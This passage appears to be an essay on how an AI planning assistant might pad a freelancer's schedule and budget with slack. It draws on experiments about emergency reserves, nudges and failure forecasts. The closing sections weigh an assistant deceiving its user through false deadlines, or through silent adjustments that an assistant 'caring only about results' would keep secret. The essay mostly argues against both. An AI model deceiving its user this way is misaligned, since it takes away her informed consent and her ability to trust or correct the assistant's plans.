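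Dana will probably start later if the only date she sees is eleven days away, in line with Parkinson's law. But the assistant shouldn't necessarily remove the slack, since a compulsory session every evening would give her five chances to fail instead of one.

### Seven days with two emergency skips

A strict plan can cause lapses too. If Dana has to work on all five evenings, there is a 40% chance that she breaks the plan on Monday and a 64% chance that she has broken it by Tuesday night. She may then see little point in working on Wednesday. Psychologists call this the what-the-hell effect. In classic experiments, dieters who believed they had just eaten something high in calories then ate more ice cream than dieters who had eaten the same food but believed it was low in calories.

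Sharif and Shu, in *Nudging persistence after failure through emergency reserves*, tested a form of slack designed to prevent this. An emergency reserve is explicit slack, kept separate from the target, that people are somewhat reluctant to use. The researchers recorded each participant's usual steps for a week, then set a daily step goal 20% higher. They randomly assigned 273 students and staff to one of four weekly goals for the next four weeks. One group had to meet the step goal on all seven days and another on five. The other two had a seven-day goal with emergency skips, which they could claim after a missed day by clicking a red button. No money depended on whether participants met their goals.

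| Weekly goal | Days a week on which people met their step goal | Chance of meeting it the day after a miss | Same, after the first miss of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 2.83 | 37% | 38% |
| Five days | 3.11 | 44% | 42% |
| Seven days, with eight skips to use over the four weeks | 3.82 | 48% | 54% |
| Seven days, with two skips a week | 4.00 | 55% | 60% |

The last column counts only first misses on days one to five, when people with a five-day goal could still reach it.

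The comparison between the second and fourth rows matters most for an assistant. Both goals allow exactly two missed days a week and differ only in how they describe those days. The fourth group met their step goal on almost one more day a week than the second. If people had treated the skips as permission, the fourth group should have done no better.

*Designing More Effective Goals by Using Emergency Reserves*, Sharif and Shu's earlier working paper on the same experiment, points to the same conclusion. People given two skips a week apparently tried to save them. They met their step goal on all seven days in about 10% of weeks, compared with 6% for people with the strict goal and 2.5% for those with a five-day goal, though the difference between the skips and the strict goal could be due to chance.

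The working paper also gives a reason to keep the reserve weekly. The monthly allowance beat the strict goal only among people who scored fairly high on a self-control questionnaire, while the weekly allowance helped people at every level. The evidence for this difference was borderline, but it makes sense that someone who lapses a lot could use up a month's skips in the first ten days.

Sharif and Shu then ran four online experiments with word searches and proofreading puzzles. In the largest, with 1,206 people, participants got either an easy puzzle or one that most people couldn't solve. Among those with a strict goal, people given the hard puzzle then attempted an average of 1.50 of the three remaining puzzles, compared with 2.03 for people given the easy one. Among those who could use an emergency point after failing, the averages were 2.02 and 2.04, so the hard puzzle hardly changed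 how many they attempted.

Two of the experiments tested when people should get the slack. In one, 196 people each had one emergency point. Some received it at the start, and the others could claim it right after failing a puzzle. Of those who could claim it after failing, 78% tried the next puzzle, compared with 55% of those who had it from the start. This suggests that spare evenings scheduled from the beginning may do little to get Dana back to her desk after a bad Wednesday.

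All this evidence comes from the same two researchers, so an independent replication would be valuable. The field experiment lasted only four weeks, and most participants were young women at one university. Even the most successful group missed three days a week on average, more than its two skips covered. Sharif and Shu also expect a much larger reserve to help less, because people would try less hard to avoid using it.

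### Coming back after a missed session

A much bigger field experiment tested another way to help people recover. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues) compared 54 four-week programmes among 61,293 members of an American gym chain. The most successful one paid people a bonus for coming back after a missed workout. According to Kish (2021), in *Huge New Study Identifies Dozens of Ways to Boost Exercise*, the bonus was about a dime, on top of the quarter or so they earned for every workout. Missing a workout to get the bonus would therefore have lost them money.

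The effect was real but modest. Members in the control group went to the gym about 1.4 times a week, and Collins's *Megastudy scepticism* puts the gains from the programmes that worked at between 0.14 and 0.40 extra visits. Part of that gain was unrelated to missed workouts. According to the website Clearer Thinking, every programme also included a workout schedule, text reminders and small payments, and this basic package alone added about 0.14 visits. Only four of the 52 more elaborate programmes clearly beat it, by less than 0.27 visits a week. With that many comparisons, two or three would be expected to succeed by chance. The return bonus is more likely than the others to have a real effect because two separate versions of it worked.

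Milkman and colleagues found that only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. Public health professors and behavioural science consultants couldn't predict which programmes would work. That is a good reason not to rely too much on intuitions about slack, including the one that it makes people lazy.

Dana's assistant could also let her make up a missed session at another time. Beshears, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Creating Exercise Habits Using Incentives*, studied this kind of flexibility with 2,508 Google employees who wanted to exercise more. Everyone picked a two-hour window that suited them. For four weeks, some earned $3 or $7 for each weekday visit to the company gym within their window, and others earned the same for visiting at any time of day. People with flexible times made 0.19 more visits a week than people with fixed times. In the four weeks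 after the payments stopped, they made 0.10 more visits a week, but that difference could be due to chance.

Beshears and colleagues had good reason to expect the opposite, since psychologists think habits form when people do something at the same time and place. So they also compared people who earned $7 for exercising at fixed times with people who earned $3 for exercising at flexible times. The two groups exercised about equally often during the four weeks of payments, but afterward the fixed-time group's visits fell by 0.14 a week more than the flexible group's.

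This experiment tested when people exercised, not how many sessions they could miss. It supports moving Wednesday's session to Thursday when something comes up, but provides little evidence about booking six evenings that Dana may never need. The result may also depend on people's work schedules. Beshears and colleagues think fixed times could work better for people whose best time to exercise is the same every day.

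### The same charge against relapse prevention

Addiction therapists have argued for decades about whether planning for a lapse encourages one. In the 1980s the psychologists Alan Marlatt and Judith Gordon developed relapse prevention, a treatment for people who have stopped drinking, smoking or taking drugs. Clients learn to recognise risky situations and practise getting through them. They also plan what to do if they lapse, such as leaving the bar immediately after a first drink and phoning someone they trust. Critics objected that preparing clients for a lapse leads them to think it is all right to have one. Defenders compared the treatment to a fire drill, which prepares people for a fire without encouraging them to start one.

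Marlatt and Gordon's reasoning is close to Sharif and Shu's. Marlatt and Gordon thought that people who see one drink as proof that they are hopeless are more likely to keep drinking, so the therapist teaches them to treat it as a mistake they can recover from, while keeping the goal of not drinking.

Trials of relapse prevention don't support the critics' fear, but they show limited benefits. Jennifer Irvin and colleagues (1999) combined 26 studies with about 9,500 participants and found a small benefit for substance use, with a correlation of 0.14 between treatment and outcome, and a larger benefit for general functioning. Kathleen Carroll (1996) reviewed 24 randomised trials and found that relapse prevention generally did better than no treatment but not consistently better than other treatments. It also seemed to make relapses less severe. A 2019 Cochrane review found no clear benefit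 from teaching skills for avoiding relapse to people who had already stopped smoking.

If planning for a lapse seriously encouraged lapses, at least some of these reviews should have found that treated people did worse. But the trials tested the whole treatment, and the benefits of practicing how to handle risky situations could have hidden some harm from the planning. Checking for that harm would require comparing the full treatment with a version that leaves out the plan for a first drink.

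Relapse prevention is also a poor model for most kinds of slack. A therapist who prepares a client for a lapse doesn't allow them two optional drinks a week. For Dana, the closest equivalent to relapse prevention would be an assistant that has a plan ready for the morning after a missed session, such as a free hour at lunch and the file already open. That seems the safest way to plan for her lapses, because it doesn't make Wednesday's session less necessary.

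### What separates helpful slack from harmful slack

In the experiments where slack helped, people kept a demanding target and had a small amount of slack, and they knew how much. It worked best when they claimed it after a miss. Slack looked riskier when it offered a comfortable alternative to the target or made the work seem less urgent.

That favours keeping Dana's target at five evenings a week and adding two emergency evenings, which she can claim by telling the assistant she missed a session. Cutting the target to three evenings would be more like the five-day step goal, which did only slightly better than the strict one.

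But two emergency evenings won't make the client's date safe. At her current rate, Dana has only a 42% chance of fitting five sessions into seven evenings, and she would have to keep about 83% of her evenings to raise that to 90%. Without that improvement, she needs eleven evenings to reach 90%. Six of those are spare, a far larger share than the two days in seven that Sharif and Shu tested. The assistant therefore has to use two amounts of slack, a small reserve in Dana's own plan and a much larger margin in the date it suggests for the client. If the later date tempts her to relax, the assistant can ask the client to look at a first half on Monday, so that someone notices if she hasn't started. The failed replication, though, is a reason not to expect much from an extra deadline.

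Keeping the two amounts separate also limits target drift. The assistant can update the client's date after every job based on Dana's record, but leave her target of five evenings alone until she decides to change it. If the number of evenings she needs rises from 11 to 14 and then to 16, the assistant should treat this as a sign that the slack may be causing the increase, rather than just booking more evenings.

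If Dana revises a target, the timing also matters. Kaiser, Koch and Nafziger (2024), in *Does goal revision undermine self-regulation through goals?*, found that people who were asked to set a goal days before an online task chose more ambitious goals than people who were asked right at the start. If an assistant asks Dana at seven on Wednesday how much she wants to do, she will probably aim lower than she would have on Sunday.

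The same approach works for the restaurant budget. The assistant could keep $300 as the limit and add a $60 emergency reserve that Dana has to claim for a particular dinner. Just reminding her of the $300 might make things worse. *When the message hurts* (Andrieş and Walker, 2022), a field experiment in Romania, found that people who had set themselves a savings goal saved less if they got text messages about saving, especially if the goal was high. Andrieş and Walker suspect that the messages drew attention to how unrealistic the goals were. Among people who got no messages, those with goals saved more than those without. Since Dana usually spends $420, she might do better with a limit of $360 for the first few months than with a weekly text about $300.

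### Tests that would settle it for assistants

None of these experiments involved an AI assistant. The participants had the same goal throughout, usually for a few minutes or a few weeks. An assistant can adjust its plans after every job for years, so an effect too small to notice in a month could add up to a lot of drift. The assistant also chooses the slack, and people may react differently to slack they didn't ask for.

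A good trial would randomly assign users to the plan exactly as they stated it, a version with a lower target, one with a declared emergency reserve, or one with extra time that the assistant added without drawing attention to it. The researchers would need to follow users for at least six months and record how much work they finished as well as how many sessions they kept, because someone with eleven planned evenings can skip more of them than someone with five and still get more done. The researchers should also check whether the slack each user needs keeps growing.

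Dana's assistant couldn't answer the question by experimenting on her alone. To reliably detect a fall in her follow-through rate from 60% to 50%, it would need to compare roughly 385 evenings with slack to 385 without. At five planned evenings a week, that would take about three years, and she would probably have changed by then for other reasons. A company with thousands of users could collect data on that many evenings in a week, although it would need more than about 770 in total because one person's evenings tend to be alike.

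## When to tell the user about an adjustment

An assistant that gives Dana two emergency evenings has to tell her about them, because she can't claim a reserve she has never heard of. But it could add the larger margin in the client's date without a word, or even tell her that the job is due sooner than it is. Hosts face the same kind of choice with a friend who always turns up half an hour late. Suppose that dinner is at half past seven, and that Dana's client has agreed to Thursday, which leaves her eleven evenings for a job that needs five:

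| Practice | What the host does | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| False deadline | Tells the friend that dinner is at seven | Tells Dana that the client needs the translation on Monday |
| Silent slack | Says half past seven, and makes a stew that can wait until eight | Keeps all eleven evenings clear without explaining why |
| General policy, disclosed once | Tells the regular guests that dinner always starts late, because people do | Tells Dana during setup that it uses her record to add time to her plans |
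| Each adjustment, disclosed with its reason | Tells the friend there will be stew because he is usually late | Tells Dana that it allowed eleven evenings because she works on 60% of the evenings she plans to |

### Where deception comes in

On the usual definition, lying is saying something you believe is false to make someone else believe it, so the host who says seven is lying, even if the motive is kind. The lie also hurts the friend most on the night he finally makes an effort to be on time. He leaves work early, misses his daughter's bedtime, and arrives at seven to find the host in the shower. Likewise, Dana might decline to see an old friend who is in town on Sunday so she can meet a Monday deadline that doesn't exist.

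An assistant that adds slack without telling the user can deceive her even if it never states anything false. If it fills eleven evenings with entries that read "translate, 7 to 9 pm", Dana may conclude that the job will take 22 hours and quote the next client a higher price. If it only steers dinner invitations away from those evenings, she probably won't form any false belief that matters. One way to check whether the plan depends on her not knowing about the slack is to consider whether it would still work if she asked why Wednesday is free and got a true answer.

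The other two practices don't deceive anyone, as long as the assistant gives its real reasons. Saying "The client seems flexible" would be misleading if the real reason is that Dana skips two evenings in five.

People sometimes ask to be fooled, for instance by setting their own clocks five minutes fast. If Dana asks her assistant to show her early dates, it is doing something more like bluffing at poker than lying. But this works only if she thinks most of the dates are real. In the earlier example of present bias, working tonight was worth 2 to her, and working tomorrow instead seemed to be worth 6. Suppose she reaches the stated deadline and thinks there is a probability q that it is real. If she waits and it is real, she gets nothing. If it isn't, she has another evening. So waiting is worth

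6 × (1 − q),

and she works tonight only if this is less than 2, which means that q has to be above two-thirds. An assistant that moved more than about one date in three would therefore lose its hold on her, even with her permission.

### Why an assistant might keep quiet

The usual argument for secrecy is that people spend any buffer they know about. A naive Dana with present bias would spend it, although the experiments on slack gave mixed results. A false deadline would avoid the problem only if tight deadlines make people work, and the evidence for that has weakened. Hyndman and Bisin failed to replicate the original experiment, and Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, has identified four major red flags in the original data, including effects that looked implausibly large.

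A low forecast could also discourage people. Bradley Turnwald and colleagues (2019) had people run on a treadmill, then told them at random that they had either a good or a bad version of a gene for endurance. People who got the bad news did worse on their next run, whichever version they really had. Similarly, Dana might give up on Friday if she hears "8%", when she would otherwise have made a decent attempt.

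Explaining every adjustment would also be impractical. An assistant that plans Dana's whole week might make dozens of small ones, and reading about them all would use up the time the assistant was supposed to save. Dana would soon stop reading the explanations.

### Why it should usually tell her

The adjustments use Dana's time and money. She could otherwise spend the six spare evenings on another job or seeing friends, and she could save the $120 set aside for restaurants. She can't agree to the adjustments or refuse them if she doesn't know about them.

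Dana can also correct mistakes. Suppose the 60% comes from 12 evenings kept out of 20, but she spent four of the eight missed evenings visiting her father in hospital. Her real follow-through rate is 12 out of 16, or 75%. At that rate, nine evenings give her a 95% chance of finishing, so she could offer the client Tuesday instead of Thursday. The log doesn't record why she missed those evenings, and she won't mention the hospital visits unless she knows that the assistant is counting missed evenings.

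Dana may already have allowed for her lapses, as with her $300 budget. If that is why she asks for eleven evenings, an assistant that silently added its own correction would set aside more than twenty.

If the assistant hides its forecast, the user also loses a chance to learn about herself. She might keep offering clients Friday whenever she writes to them without its help.

Finally, Dana may find out about a false deadline, most likely when she misses it, which is the situation it is meant for. With eight evenings until the false Monday deadline, she would miss it 41% of the time, and each time she would notice that the client didn't complain. Over five jobs, the chance of this happening at least once is 93%. She would then have reason to doubt every date in her calendar, including the real ones. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews experiments on how people react when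 someone has steered their choices. In some, people thought worse of whoever had steered them when they learned about it afterwards. In others, people who knew from the start did not.

### Whether the practice could survive being public

Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if you couldn't openly announce the principle behind it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein apply a similar test, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls, to nudges. A nudge steers people by changing how they encounter a choice, without forbidding anything or changing the price much. Thaler and Sunstein think a government shouldn't adopt a policy that it couldn't or wouldn't defend to its own citizens.

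To pass the test, a company must be able to defend the practice to its users, and the practice must still work once they know about it. False deadlines usually fail on both counts. A company could hardly defend having its assistant lie about due dates, and users who knew would start adding a few days to every date they saw. The late friend would do the same. Once he worked out that seven means half past, the host would have to say half past six, and he would no longer believe the host when dinner really was at seven.

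A small false time can still work after people learn about it, though. The New York Times reported in 2009 that commuter trains left New York City one minute after their published departure times, so that passengers wouldn't have to run. A minute is too short for most people to exploit. The delay also applies to every passenger, so it doesn't single anyone out as unreliable.

Many users might accept an assistant that silently adds slack to their plans, so the company could probably defend the practice in public. But once users hear that defense, the slack is no longer silent, because the company has disclosed it once as a general policy. A company that is confident it would pass the test therefore has little reason not to publish the policy.

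The assistant should probably explain its policy on adjustments the first time it affects a real plan, using that plan as the example. A line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, because Dana won't read it. Even a notice next to a choice often fails to inform people. Michaelsen cites several experiments in which about half the participants or fewer could correctly answer a simple question about what a disclosure had told them.

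The philosopher Luc Bovens distinguishes publicity about a type of influence from publicity about each instance of it. Tax authorities announce that they carry out random audits but not whom they will audit, and few people think this is deceitful. Similarly, Dana could know that some of her dates are early without knowing which. Bovens wants people to be able to identify each instance if they wish, so he would presumably want her to be able to look up the real date.

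Henry Sidgwick rejected the test altogether. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he held that it can be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to recommend openly. A host might get away with this because only one friend has to be fooled, but if a company did it to millions of users, the press would presumably report it before long.

### Showing people their own changes of plan

The most relevant experiment tested something close to case-by-case disclosure. For *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020) recruited 274 undergraduates for two weeks and analysed the 209 who met every deadline. Each Monday morning, the students divided ten dull tasks between Monday evening and Wednesday evening. Each task involved moving 19 sliders to set positions on a screen and took a little over a minute. On Monday evening, just before starting, the students could divide the tasks again.

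The researchers then drew lots to decide which division counted. The morning's choice normally had a one-in-five chance of being drawn, but students could raise this to four in five by "committing". They also stated how many extra tasks they would do to commit, which measured how much they wanted to hold themselves to the morning's choice.

At the start of the second week, about half the students saw a message about their first week. It showed whether they had moved any tasks on Monday evening and how their actual bedtimes compared with the ones they had predicted. The message was neutrally worded and ended with a question about why someone's choices might change during the day.

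Among students who didn't get the message, each task put off in week one was associated with putting off about a third of a task more in week two, but this link disappeared among those who got it. For each task they had put off, students who got the message also became willing to do 0.44 more extra tasks in return for commitment.

Breig and colleagues used these results to separate two causes of procrastination. Some people are too optimistic about how much else will come up, which is a misjudgement rather than a lapse, and information should help them plan better. Others have present bias. In this experiment, knowing about it wouldn't change how they divided the tasks, but it would make them want to commit. Of the students who had changed their plans, the researchers classed 39% as optimistic, 25% as present-biased, 21% as both and 15% as neither.

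The message seems to have made people's plans more realistic, but it may not have made them more diligent. Students who had put work off planned less for the following Monday, which accounted for perhaps 70% of the improvement, though the estimate is imprecise. Everyone still had to do all ten tasks. The bedtime results fit this reading. On average, students went to bed 38 minutes later than planned, and those who got the message predicted their bedtimes more accurately the next week. This suggests that if Dana saw her record, she would offer a later date herself, which would achieve most of the assistant's purpose.

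The evidence is weaker than you'd expect from the sample size. Only about 15% of the students (roughly 31) put off any work in the first week, and about as many brought work forward. The split between optimism and present bias also depends on comparing each student with one similar student who didn't get the message.

A larger study planned in Breig, Gibson and Shrader's *Why Do People Change Their Work Plans?* (2023) could settle some of this. It would recruit at least 1,000 Americans online. One group would learn how much their own choices had changed, another would get information about how hard their future tasks were likely to be, and a third would get neither. The planned sample was large enough to detect effects about half the size of the original ones. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

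### Nudges that people know about

Far more experiments have tested whether nudges still work when people know about them. In *Warning* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about their end-of-life medical care. The form already had an answer ticked for each of five treatments, such as a feeding tube. On some people's forms the ticked answers favoured comfort, and on others they favoured living longer.

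| When people learned about the ticked answers | Chose comfort, if comfort was ticked | Chose comfort, if longer life was ticked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet told | 47% | 30% | 17 points |
| Before filling in the form | 51% | 41% | 10 points |
| Afterwards, then chose again on a blank form | 47% | 36% | 11 points |

The warning weakened the default's effect but didn't remove it. In the last row, much of the influence remained even after people had learned about the ticked answers and had a blank form. An assistant that explains an adjustment only afterwards therefore can't assume that Dana is choosing as if it had never made one.

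*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. This advantage may not be real, because it disappeared in the studies that included a group without any nudge, and two corrections for missing studies reduced it to about zero, though another increased it. Still, there was no sign that disclosure does harm on average. Michaelsen's review mentions one clear exception, in which the share of people giving part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50% when they knew about the nudge.

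These results apply better to defaults than to hidden slack. About 88% of the effects that Bruns and colleagues combined came from defaults, though only two studies took place in the field with real consequences. A default works partly because changing it takes effort, even for someone who knows about it. So the assistant can probably tell Dana that it moved her sessions to the morning by default without losing the benefit. Hidden slack, if it works, does so because she doesn't know she has it. The better evidence on slack comes from emergency reserves, which people knew about and still tried not to use.

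### Forecasts of failure

Universities have tried telling students that they are likely to fail. Hasan and Khan (2023), in *An AI-based intervention for improving undergraduate STEM learning*, ran a trial with 65 students on a computing course. Three times during the term, 32 of them got an AI forecast of their final grade, with wording that ranged from "You are Good" to "You are At-Risk". Three of these students failed, compared with nine of the other 33.

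This is encouraging, but a difference of six students is small, and it was only just significant on a one-sided test. The comparison group also got false messages that the AI was unable to make a prediction, which Hasan and Khan acknowledge may have affected those students.

Larger trials have found less. *Using a Midterm Warning System to Improve Student Performance and Engagement* (Rotondi, Rudoler and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which about half of 358 statistics students, chosen at random, received an email with their predicted grade. Their average final grade was 73.5%, compared with 72.1% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Effects of Early Warning Emails on Student Performance* (Klenke, Massing and colleagues, 2021) also found a positive effect from emailing students with a low predicted chance of passing an exam, but the estimate was too imprecise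 to rely on. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) describes a clearer result from a trial by Han and colleagues, in which students with a 31–40% predicted chance of completing their studies were more likely to stay if they received motivational contact. An assistant could offer that kind of encouragement without quoting a percentage.

Gareth Hollands and colleagues (2016) combined 18 studies on telling people their genetic risk of disease and found that it had no clear effect, good or bad, on smoking, diet or exercise. The studies dealt with illness rather than predictions that someone will break a plan, so they are only loosely relevant to Dana.

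Averages can hide harm to some people. Experts quoted in *Lost in Translation* (2022) warn that "at risk" labels can stigmatise and demotivate students. One adds that a tutoring system that underestimates girls and women could make some of them doubt their own ability, even if it never shows them its forecast and only gives them easier work. Not telling people about a low forecast therefore doesn't fully protect them from it. Dana might guess that the forecast was low if her assistant stopped suggesting ambitious jobs.

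### When to say it, and how

The best time to tell the user is before she makes the plan. The warning about the tax form worked on day one and would have been too late on day two, and Breig and colleagues showed participants their records just before the participants divided up the next week's tasks. Planning some days ahead also seems to help in itself. In *Self-Set Goals Are Effective Self-Regulation Tools*, Kaiser, Koch and Nafziger found that people did more work if they had set a goal a few days earlier than if they set one right at the start, even though many revised the earlier goal.

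White's limit on self-prediction implies that the 60% forecast won't help Dana decide whether to work at seven on Wednesday. She might even take it as permission to skip. But the assistant can tell her how her decision would change her chance of finishing by Thursday. On the first of her eleven evenings, working would raise that chance to about 95%, and skipping would lower it to 83%. If she has three sessions left and six evenings to do them in, the figures are 91% and 68%. These figures use the same forecast for later evenings but don't predict what she will do tonight.

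After a user misses a task planned for Wednesday, the assistant can ask her on Friday whether the cause was a lapse or a fever, and correct its log. But this is a bad time to tell her for the first time that it has been padding her plans for months.

The wording of the message matters too. *How You Say It Matters* describes a hypothetical student who receives an anonymous message that she is failing a course and takes it as proof that she was never college material. Rotondi and colleagues tried to avoid this reaction by giving students with low predicted grades only a gentle reminder of the consequences, with links to places where they could get help.

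"You will not do this" is a poor message for Dana because it treats her decision as already made, and it is inaccurate because an 8% chance isn't zero. "You usually need eleven evenings" is much kinder and gives her something to plan with, but it is also inaccurate. At her current rate, she would usually need eight evenings or fewer, and eleven would be enough nine times out of ten. A better message would be "Going by your last few months, eleven evenings would be enough for a job like this about nine times out of ten. Has anything changed?" The 8% for Friday and the 90% for Thursday come from the same record, but the 90% describes a plan she can carry out.

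Naming a cause that Dana can do something about also helps. In *Showing Academic Performance Predictions during Term Planning* (2021), a planning tool gave students a predicted grade for each course and showed what had raised or lowered it, such as the combined difficulty of the courses they wanted to take that term. A student could respond by dropping a course, just as Dana could eat at home if dinners out make her skip sessions.

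### What the client may be told

The client relies on the date, so they need to know how firm it is, but not Dana's 60%, her television habits or her restaurant bills. The assistant can therefore offer Thursday without giving a reason, much as a builder can quote six weeks without saying which workers tend to be late.

The assistant still has to word this carefully. "Dana can promise Thursday" is fair if she is willing to promise it and has a 90% chance of finishing by then. "Thursday is the earliest she could possibly finish" is false, because she could finish this Friday if she worked every evening. "She is fully booked until then" is also false. If the client asks for an earlier date, the assistant could reply that Dana is aiming for this Friday but would rather commit to Thursday.

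American lawyers work under a similar pair of rules. They generally have to keep a client's information confidential, but they also mustn't knowingly make a false statement of material fact to anyone else. If Dana tells her assistant to write that Friday is certain, it should refuse and tell her why. It shouldn't secretly email her client about her record, because few people would give an assistant access to their calendar if it might report them to their customers.

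Some cases are harder, such as when the translation is for a court hearing and the client would lose without it. Dana then has a strong duty to give a realistic date. The assistant can press her to do so and decline to send anything misleading, but she can still write the email herself. A rule that let the assistant override her would have to specify how much harm justifies doing so, and the assistant would be relying on a forecast that could be wrong.

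Dana may also find it hard to keep her record private if other translators share theirs. Suppose reliable translators let their assistants share their on-time rates to win work. Clients would then assume that anyone who doesn't share has a bad record. That would give the better translators among those who are left a reason to share too, and the process would repeat with the rest. Economists call this unravelling. Dana would still have a right to keep her record private, but she would lose jobs if she used it.

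### Conditions for each practice

Most assistants could combine the two open practices by explaining the general policy once, mentioning large adjustments as they make them, and keeping small ones in a list that the user can check. The table shows when each practice seems defensible and gives an example of someone who would object to it.

| Practice | Defensible if | Who would disagree |
|---|---|---|
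| False deadline | Dana asked for early dates, can get the real one whenever she asks, and nobody else relies on the false one | Sidgwick, who could allow it without her request if it did enough good and stayed secret |
| Silent slack | It is small and easy to undo, costs her nothing she would mind losing, and the assistant explains it if she asks | Marušić and White, who might object that it sets her word aside without letting her answer |
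| General policy, disclosed once | She understands it, can switch it off, and can look up each adjustment | Actualists, if she would switch it off and then do worse |
| Each adjustment, disclosed with its reason | It affects a promise, moves a noticeable sum of money, or takes up time she could have used | The experts in *Lost in Translation*, if the message labels her or quotes a risk figure that she can't use |

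The actualists' objection is the hardest to answer, because naive users are the most likely to switch the policy off. An assistant that cared only about results would then keep adding slack in secret. But it can protect Dana's clients without secrecy by refusing to tell them that a doubtful date is safe. Secrecy would mainly protect Dana from the consequences of her own choice to turn down the help after hearing the forecast.
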